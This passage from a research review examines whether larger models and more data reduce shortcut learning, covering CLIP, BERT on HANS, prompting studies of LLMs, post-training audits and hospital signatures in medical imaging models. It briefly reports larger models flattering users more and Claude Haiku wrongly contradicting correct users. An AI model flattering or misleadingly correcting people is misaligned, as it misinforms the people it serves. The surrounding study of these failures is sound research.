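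But coverage can't be the whole explanation. CLIP's 88% accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, so it had learned something that carried over. The 2023 experiment suggests how this might work. It tested whether a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats can recognize a sketch of a dog. If it can, it has learned the dog's shape well enough to use it in a new style, though it still needed sketches of other things. Similarly, a model might recognize a cow on a beach after training on other animals on beaches. A dataset would then have to cover each kind of background, which is much easier than covering every combination of animal and background.

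CLIP can also learn a core feature and still follow the shortcut. In *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs and correctly classified only about 42% of the spiders on beaches, below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper argues that CLIP has learned features of both the animals and their surroundings, and often relies on the wrong ones. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) made CLIP more robust on Waterbirds by finding internal components that mainly encode backgrounds or locations and setting them to zero. This would have helped little if CLIP hadn't also learned to recognize the birds.

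Diverse pretraining can't protect a model from later training on narrow data. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels, accuracy fell by 4.7 points on renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. It rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, whose makers copied ImageNet's method of collecting pictures. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which tested 89 models on pictures sorted by how strongly they contain spurious cues, also found that CLIP lost much of its effective robustness after this step. The features did not change, so the loss came entirely from how the new classifier used them.

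## Tests and audits of language models

Language models test this belief better than most image models do, since the largest have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on a large share of the public web. They now do much better on the classic tests of shortcuts in language. But they still pick up accidental patterns from their prompts and from the smaller datasets that developers use to turn them into assistants, and making the models larger doesn't reliably prevent this.

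### Sentences that share words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The usual training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 pairs, and paid workers wrote the second sentence of each. When the second sentence follows from the first, it often reuses the same words, so a model can do well by looking for shared words.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect this shortcut. In each of its 30,000 pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half of them. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge," but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor."

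BERT, one of the best models of the time, scored 84% on MNLI. The table shows its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would score 50%.

| How the second sentence reuses the first | It follows | It doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the words, rearranged or with gaps | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | 99% | 4% |
| A complete grammatical unit, such as a clause | 98% | 16% |

BERT predicted that the second sentence followed from the first in nearly every case. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy on a sample of the sentence pairs. Online workers averaged only 76%, but they were about equally accurate whether or not the second sentence followed, so shared words don't seem to have misled them.

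MNLI has few training examples that could correct the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that fit it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could label these pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

BERT had probably learned the relevant grammar, because other tests showed that it could distinguish subjects from objects. Yet it got every pair wrong in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object. Like the Waterbirds networks that could recognize a bird but relied on the background, BERT had a core feature that it didn't use.

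Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% in every category. Some of this gain came from learning the particular sentence patterns in those pairs. When the researchers left out pairs in which the second sentence follows from a passive first sentence, but kept those in which it doesn't, BERT got every pair of the omitted kind wrong. Apparently it had replaced its earlier shortcut with the rule that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

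### Pretraining and the rare exceptions

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compared models that differed in size and in the amount of pretraining text. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT. The base version of BERT has 110 million parameters and the large version has 340 million.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
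|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Both kinds of scale helped, as the weak claim predicts. However, a model that always answers that the second sentence follows from the first scores 50% on HANS. The best model scored 77.1%. If it got every pair right where the second sentence does follow, it got only about 54% of the pairs right where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

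Tu and colleagues then tested whether pretraining had taught the models to avoid the shortcut or had only made them better at learning from exceptions. By their count, MNLI contains 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. They sorted the pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first by how many words the two sentences share, and removed those with the most. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did no better on HANS than guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. The largest model with the most pretraining text did slightly better than the others, but it still depended on the exceptions.

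The theoretical results suggested that a model can't learn to drop a shortcut if the data contains no exceptions to it. In this experiment, pretraining on 160 GB of text didn't remove that limit, but it did let a model learn from a few hundred exceptions among 393,000 examples.

Scale helped much less on a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. In the training data, questions made up of the same words nearly always have the same meaning, but "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" doesn't mean the same as "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" On a test full of such pairs, every model scored between 36% and 43%, and the largest did slightly worse than BERT without pretraining. The training data contain only 247 such exceptions, and the test's questions are longer and more complicated than the sentences in HANS. When the researchers trained the models on examples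 like those in each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the questions rose slowly to about 90%, even with almost 12,000 examples. A few hundred exceptions may therefore be enough to correct some shortcuts but far too few to correct others.

Longer training also made BERT rely less on the shortcut. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have missed the later gains on HANS.

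Size helped less in a study of ordinary changes in text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as reviews of restaurants serving a different cuisine. Pretrained models usually lost much less accuracy than older ones. On one task, an older network's performance fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. But larger versions of BERT and a related model, ALBERT, didn't have a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar text.

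RoBERTa had a smaller gap than BERT, which Hendrycks and colleagues attributed partly to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because models built on GloVe, an older method, were less robust than BERT even though GloVe had used about 840 billion words and word fragments, compared with BERT's 3 billion.

These findings are compatible with the gains from size on HANS, because the two studies measured different things. A BERT model trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other conversations and 82.3% on letters. A model can do well on such a test by relying on the shortcut, even though the scores look like excellent generalization. Workers wrote the second sentences in the same way for both genres, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that exceptions to the shortcut are equally rare in all of MNLI's genres.

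### Newer models on the same kind of test

Newer language models don't need fine-tuning for each task, so researchers can test them on HANS with prompts, with or without worked examples. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with 530 billion parameters, several thousand times as many as BERT's base version. With no examples, the model scored 51.6% on HANS, about the same as guessing. It scored 60.0% with one example and 73.2% with several. GPT-2, a much smaller model, stayed near 50% however many examples it had.

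Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1 models. All three did poorly without examples in the prompt, and a single example helped a lot. Performance improved with size, from 8 billion to 70 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models had trained on the same amount of text, so this is fairly clean evidence that size helps. But the examples probably came from HANS itself, and if so, some would have been exceptions to the shortcut. The larger models may have been better at learning from those exceptions, much as pretrained BERT was.

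In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, without giving it examples, on HANS pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. GPT-4 was right on 100% of the pairs with rearranged words, 73.5% of those with an unbroken run of words and 80.0% of those with a complete grammatical unit, compared with 16%, 4% and 16% for BERT. On these pairs, GPT-4 relied on word overlap far less than BERT did.

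A different shortcut still misled GPT-4. In MNLI, a second sentence that contains a word such as "not" often contradicts the first. Yuan and colleagues added irrelevant truths such as "and green is not red" to ordinary MNLI sentences. The additions didn't change the right answers, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for the same kind of cue in eight more recent models, including Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They deleted all the nouns from each pair of sentences, which often leaves too little for a person to judge, and measured how much of its accuracy above chance a model kept:

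share kept = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance).

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 70% has therefore kept 65% of its advantage over guessing.

Models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool earlier models and so left fewer cues. One explanation is that the models had memorized MNLI, which is widely available online. To rule this out, the researchers made 368 new pairs based on text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its known cues.

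When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the pairs that imitated MNLI (50% to 75%) than on the pairs without cues (37% to 57%). When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", all seven models they tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs without cues. The models had never seen these pairs, so memorization can't explain the result.

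The same experiment shows that the newer models depend little on these cues. On complete sentences with no cues, they were right 93% to 98% of the time, one to five points lower than on the sentences that imitated MNLI. They use the cues mainly when the rest of the sentence is missing. The new pairs were easy, though, and a single volunteer had checked most of them.

Two of the models, OLMo 3 7B and 32B, had trained on the same data and differed in size. The larger was 10 points more accurate on complete ANLI sentences. When nouns were removed, the smaller model kept 68% of its advantage on MNLI and the larger kept 70%. The extra parameters improved the model's performance on the task but did not make it less able to exploit the cues.

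### When larger models did worse

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted shortcuts in the prompt instead of the training data. They gave a model four reviews labelled positive or negative and added the same word or sentence, such as "This is a shortcut", to every review with one of the labels. They then added the same text to a new review that should get the other label. A model that had picked up the pattern would mislabel that review.

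The researchers concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The table averages their results for the OPT family of models over four datasets and two planted cues. The last column is the first accuracy minus the drop.

| Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Drop with misleading cue | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 19.2 points | 64.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 18.2 points | 64.6% |
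| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 19.5 points | 67.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 25.9 points | 64.1% |

The trend depends almost entirely on the largest model, and the remaining accuracy was about the same at every size. Tang and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped much more in the larger of two GPT-2 models, but the smaller one was right only about half the time to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose. The results are better evidence that size didn't help than that it did harm.

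It's also unclear whether the models were making a mistake. As with the stars and moons, the planted sentence and the meaning of the review predicted the labels in the prompt equally well. Larger models are also generally better at finding patterns in a few examples.

Yuan and colleagues also concluded that larger models use shortcuts more, but their results depend heavily on the prompt. The table shows accuracy on HANS sentence pairs in which the second sentence rearranges words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

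| Prompt | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% | 100.0% |
| Three examples | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% | 99.3% |
| No examples, reasoning step by step | 46.0% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 100.0% |
| Three examples with reasoning | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% | 100.0% |

The largest Llama model followed the shortcut almost every time when given three examples without reasoning, but it did best of the three Llama models when the examples included reasoning. The examples came from MNLI, where exceptions to the shortcut are rare, so they may have led the largest model to use it. This could be why examples hurt here but helped in the study by Madaan and colleagues. The smallest model was right on only 40.2% of ordinary MNLI pairs, where guessing scores 33%, so its 75.3% is not evidence that it can do the task well.

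Inverse scaling means that results get worse as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest whose results McKenzie and colleagues published in 2023, collected tasks that show it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that on these tasks the extra capacity went into unhelpful habits, such as imitating undesirable patterns or following misleading signals. Other studies found that larger models repeated common falsehoods more often, showed more social bias or flattered users more.

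In response to the contest's findings, other researchers reported that some of the curves turn upward again in larger models. This can happen if a small model is too weak to detect a misleading cue, a medium-sized one detects and follows it, and a large one can also identify it as misleading. The second row of the table above follows this pattern, falling from 75.3% to 3.6% and then rising to 99.3%, although GPT-4 differs from Llama 2 in much more than size.

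The reply weakens the case that scale makes shortcuts worse, but it supports the strong claim less than it seems to. A developer who sees a falling curve can't tell from the curve alone whether it will ever rise with larger models, or how much larger they would have to be.

### Longer reasoning

Recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer instead of making them larger. Reasoning reduced reliance on shortcuts in most of the tests by Yuan and colleagues. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes models perform worse.

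In one task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When they reasoned briefly, the models relied mostly on hours of study, a sensible assumption, but with longer reasoning some gave more weight to less relevant features. A model with no examples can rely only on its general knowledge, and a long chain of reasoning gives it more chances to arrive at a plausible but wrong connection. When the researchers added examples of real students to the prompt, the problem largely disappeared, and eight of the nine models did equally well however long they reasoned.

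Even without examples, seven of the nine models showed no clear trend on this task when they determined their own reasoning length.

Another task asked how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probability inserted before the question. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. When the researchers did not set the length of DeepSeek R1's reasoning and the prompt contained five distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer. Here they compared shorter and longer answers to the same question, so some of the long answers may have been long because the model was already confused. R1's accuracy showed no such fall when the researchers set the length, which supports this explanation.

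Performance on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize hardly declined when models reasoned for longer. Larger models and longer reasoning therefore seem to cause different mistakes, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the other.

### Accidental correlations in post-training data

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on feedback, a stage called *post-training*. They assemble the examples from many datasets, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models also learn accidental differences between these datasets. If the coding examples happen to use unusually formal language, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code.

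They built an automated audit called SURF to find such failures:

1. The researchers describe an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from a long list, such as a topic or a way of phrasing the question.
3. The model under test answers them, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
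4. The program gives more weight to features that appeared in the worst failures, and repeats the process for up to about 20 rounds.

The audit doesn't need access to a model's parameters or training data, so it works on commercial models. One failure appeared in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The failure depended on wording. Haiku wrongly rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but did not reject "Isn't 2+5=7?" in any of 20. Evidently the model could do the sum, but some feature of the question triggered a tendency to correct people.

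The researchers couldn't trace this fault to its source, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data. They could for Tülu 3, an open model with a similar fault. About 250 of its training examples correct questions with a false premise, such as the question of when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true premises, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different mixtures of examples. Removing the corrections, or adding questions with true premises and ordinary answers, reduced the false denials. The retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. The retraining was a controlled experiment on the data, so it is much stronger evidence than the search results alone.

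Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and developers fine-tuned all three on the same examples. The researchers compared them on three accidental patterns:

- giving very short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian;
- leaving out any introduction when the prompt contains the phrase "Write a Python function";
- using a particular format for a mathematical solution when the problem includes a character's backstory.

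All three models had learned the patterns. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Three patterns in one family of models are a small sample, but the largest model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, a far wider range than in most of the image experiments.

The theory would also predict this result. In Tülu 3's data, 93% of the answers to a certain kind of two-part mathematics problem end by expressing hope that the answer is correct. A model that fits these data better will reproduce the phrase more faithfully, and it has no way to distinguish this habit from the ones that developers meant to teach.

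The audit produced 75 final prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user in 52% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 39% and the more capable Opus 4.5 in 9%. These prompts are the worst cases that a long search could find, and such failures are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. Adding Anthropic's own standing instructions to the prompt also made them much less frequent. The more capable model's advantage didn't hold for other behaviours. For example, Opus wrote unnecessary code more often than the other two, and it treated one message about a child locked in a room as a riddle.

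Other comparisons of size after post-training give equally mixed results. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on data with a planted cue. On one instruction-following task with a strong cue, the smallest model scored 33.8% and the largest 31.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. With a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, the smallest scored 35.8% and the largest 38.2%.

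Size can help more when developers first remove the accidental patterns. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules. In randomly generated problems, a conclusion is more likely to follow if it appears often in the rules, so a model can do fairly well by counting how often it appears. They added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation between this count and the right answer from 0.43 to 0.08. With this and other changes to the training, adding layers improved the models' performance on an unfamiliar kind of problem. These models are tiny and the problems are artificial, but the result is consistent with the image experiments, where larger networks did better on balanced data.

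### Confident factual errors

Spurious correlations can also make language models state false facts with confidence. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. They linked surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and varied the strength of the link. At a strength of 0.9, the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time, and the attribute was otherwise random.

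They trained models on half of these people and taught them to answer "I don't know" about anyone else. As the link grew stronger, the models refused less often when asked about people they had not been trained on, and recalled fewer facts about the people they had. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters all showed the same decline. Common methods for detecting false statements also became less reliable, because many of them look for signs of uncertainty and these models were confident.

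Guessing a stranger's birthplace from their surname is statistically sensible in this experiment, but presenting the guess as knowledge is a mistake. At a strength of 0.9, the guess is right at least 90% of the time, so there is no reason for a larger model to learn a different association.

Wang and colleagues describe such errors as immune to scaling, which is too strong a conclusion from models with at most 1 billion parameters. They also tested much larger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, on factual questions, but not to compare sizes. For each question, they measured how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When these appeared together more often, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently, even when the answers were wrong. This suggests strong associations still mislead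 large models, though Wikipedia articles are only a rough guide to what a model learned in training.

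## Failures reported from medicine and other real use

Some of the best-documented shortcuts outside standard benchmarks come from medicine. Each hospital has its own scanners, labels and procedures, which leave traces in its images, and each treats a different mix of patients. A network that identifies the hospital can therefore predict which diseases are likely without detecting any sign of them. Researchers can often expose this shortcut by testing the network at another hospital.

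### Pneumonia and the source of an X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

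A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first score is misleading because more than 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any image, scores 0.861. This ranking can't distinguish patients within a single hospital, where the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

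Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient made this easy, but the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of an image alone.

To test whether differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets. Each set had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the rate at each hospital varied across the sets.

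| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network scored higher on the ordinary test and tended to score lower in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the ordinary and Indiana scores was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets.

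Data from a second hospital may still have helped. On the Indiana images, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher (0.815) than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725), although with 39 cases the difference could be chance. The network may have learned both more about pneumonia and a shortcut from the additional images.

Training a network for use at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. The pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% in the inpatient wards.

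A shortcut can be useless even if it works at every hospital. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube because doctors have already treated the patient. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube, and would then miss untreated patients.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors the same way. They took 408 positive images from an online collection, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and negative images from an NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays.

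The detectors did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The researchers then trained detectors on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, but performance again fell sharply on images from elsewhere.

They also edited individual X-rays. When they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image, the odds of COVID-19 that the detector gave the negative image rose about a millionfold. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These are single examples, but swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

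Networks could also learn real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. Some of the performance that remained on the Valencia images may also have come from shortcuts, because patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both collections. A test at a new hospital can therefore miss a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues found that a good average at a new hospital can also hide failures for many patients.

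Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. One of them, AlexNet, has more parameters than the main detector, so this wasn't a clean test of size. The detectors were also trained in the ordinary way, without the extra weight on rare groups that made size harmful in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment.

How people assemble a dataset seems to matter more than its size. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from the Valencia project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positive images, so a dataset that passes a test for these two shortcuts may still contain others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found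 a lack of clinically usable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic. It names shortcuts as a major reason and adds that more data doesn't necessarily help.

Cases like these show that a failure can happen, and an experiment like the one with pneumonia rates can identify its cause. But they don't show how common such failures are, because researchers look for shortcuts where they expect to find them. They also don't show whether scale has made failures rarer, since the number of reports could rise simply because more hospitals use AI. To find out, we would need to know how often small and large systems fail when people examine both equally closely. Researchers in pathology have recently come closer to this by comparing many models on the same images.

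### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the tissue differently, and these differences are visible in the images. Developers now train *foundation models*, large networks meant to serve many purposes, on up to millions of slides, mostly without labels. A hospital can then train a small classifier on a foundation model's features for its own task.

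de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated, over all images,

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

If an average image has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 25 from its medical centre, the index is 1.2. Virchow2 reached that score, and the other nine models scored below 1. A simple classifier could also identify the centre from the features more accurately than the cancer type, though some images may have shown too little tissue to identify the cancer.

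A model trained to describe images should encode how they differ, so encoding the hospital isn't necessarily a fault. Training a new last layer might also remove the reliance on the hospital, as it did with backgrounds on Waterbirds. de Jong and colleagues doubt that this would fully work, because the features that encode the hospital probably overlap with those that encode disease. When they classified images by their nearest neighbours, images from the same centre that showed a different cancer caused a disproportionate share of the mistakes. For one model, Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

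A larger study of 20 models appeared in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose staff took part, the models' features could be used to identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy samples.

### Whether larger pathology models do better

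*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that hospital and scanner traits dominate these models' features regardless of the scale of the training data. The 20-model study was more favourable to scale. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), that study's robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. BIFOLD adds that larger models trained on more diverse data were among the best, but that all 20 had weaknesses. These results support the weak claim, but they can't separate the effects of model size, amount of data and diversity of data.

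Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, also tested 20 models, including several pairs from the same developers. For each of 20,400 images, they compared two distances:

- the distance to the most similar images of the same tissue type from another hospital;
- the distance to the most similar images of a different tissue type from the same hospital.

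If the second distance is no greater than the first, the hospital matters at least as much as the tissue. The table shows how often this happened.

| Models compared | Main change | Share of images where the hospital dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow and Virchow2 | Same size, more slides from more hospitals | 22.1% → 12.9% |
| UNI and UNI2-h | Larger, with more data | 65.1% → 37.0% |
| Phikon and Phikon-v2 | Larger, with more data | 90.5% → 93.2% |
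| Hibou-B and Hibou-L | Larger | 73.7% → 99.3% |
| H-optimus-0 and H0-mini | Much smaller, trained to imitate the first | 31.5% → 18.0% |

Size alone doesn't solve the problem. Comparing the two Virchow models comes closest to isolating the effect of data, since both have 632 million parameters, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. Virchow trained on 1.5 million slides from one cancer centre, and Virchow2 on 3.1 million from that centre and others around the world. But the diversity of the data and the training method changed along with the amount of data.

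DINOv2, which was trained on general images rather than tissue, had a share of 34.5%, lower than 12 of the 20 pathology models. It was also the worst at telling tumours from normal tissue. The results were better on two other sets of images, where the tissue mattered more than the hospital for the typical image in nearly every model, but the hospital still mattered more in the worst tenth of images for all 20.

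In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested pathology models on images altered with blur, noise and different staining. They found little gain in robustness beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, though the pathology models still did better than older, smaller networks. These tests measure sensitivity to image quality, which is related to hospital signatures but not the same.

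The best results for a recent large model come from its developers at the German company Aignostics. *Atlas 2* (2026) presents a model that was more robust than all its competitors. Two faster versions also beat the competitors on robustness, so the full model's size can't be the whole explanation. Aignostics researchers helped create the 20-model benchmark, so they knew what to improve. That is a good reason to expect progress from measuring the problem as well as from scale.

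General-purpose models may have an advantage over pathology models here. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested which of two tissue images models judged more like a third. The right answer showed the same tissue type on a different slide, and the wrong answer showed another tissue type on the same slide. On one set of breast cancer slides, five pathology models were right only 19% to 23% of the time and six general multimodal models 35% to 46%, while guessing would give 50%. On colorectal slides, the pathology models scored 55% to 72% and the general models 64% to 75%.

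The general models also had an advantage because the prompt told them to ignore differences in staining and preparation, an instruction the pathology models didn't receive. Zhang and colleagues found that more training data didn't solve the problem for the pathology models, and they blame the training objective.

### Effects on diagnosis

A hospital signature in a model's features harms patients only if it changes a diagnosis. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether it does with six foundation models and four cancer tasks, each with slides from two hospitals. They kept the number of training slides fixed and changed the mix to gradually strengthen the connection between hospital and diagnosis, from none to the strongest possible. The test slides had no such connection.

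Accuracy fell as the connection grew stronger. The strongest connection has no exceptions, as with the stars and moons, so the outcome depends on the features learned in pretraining. With the simpler of two methods for combining a slide's patches, CONCH had the highest average accuracy over the whole range, at 85.0, where guessing would score about 50. KEEP came second at 76.5, while Virchow2 scored 72.2 and H-optimus-1 67.7. H-optimus-1 has more than a billion parameters, and CONCH is far smaller but learned from images paired with text. KEEP was the only other model trained with text.

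Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard statistical correction that removes each hospital's typical shift from the features, but it lowered the score in 34 of 48 set-ups. BIFOLD says the corrections in the 20-model study substantially reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The benefit of correction therefore seems to depend on the method and the data. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) found that data diversity mattered more for general performance than data volume.

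### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

A hospital that builds on a foundation model may also inherit a shortcut from it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that others had adapted to medical images. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy overall. But on images from the online COVID-19 collection that DeGrave and colleagues had used, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without the disease. The test included only 25 such patients, so the exact rate is uncertain.

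The researchers then traced which parts of two images made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, these parts often included the writing on the X-rays, which is often useful for CLIP's task of matching images to text. Pretraining was probably not the only cause, because the classifier's own training data also encouraged shortcuts. Most of its negative images came from a different source than the positive ones.

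Kauffmann and colleagues found similar problems in ordinary photographs. Three pretrained models rated pictures of fish as similar because of the people in them. Two of these models learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both crops. When the researchers tested only pictures with people and balanced the types of fish, the accuracy of one of these two models fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. The accuracy of a network trained on labels fell only from 86.2% to 84.2%. This suggests that the training method can create a shortcut even with a large dataset.

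When the researchers added a logo to every picture, CLIP's accuracy on pictures of trucks fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text restored it to 85.0%, but someone first had to discover that CLIP was relying on the text.

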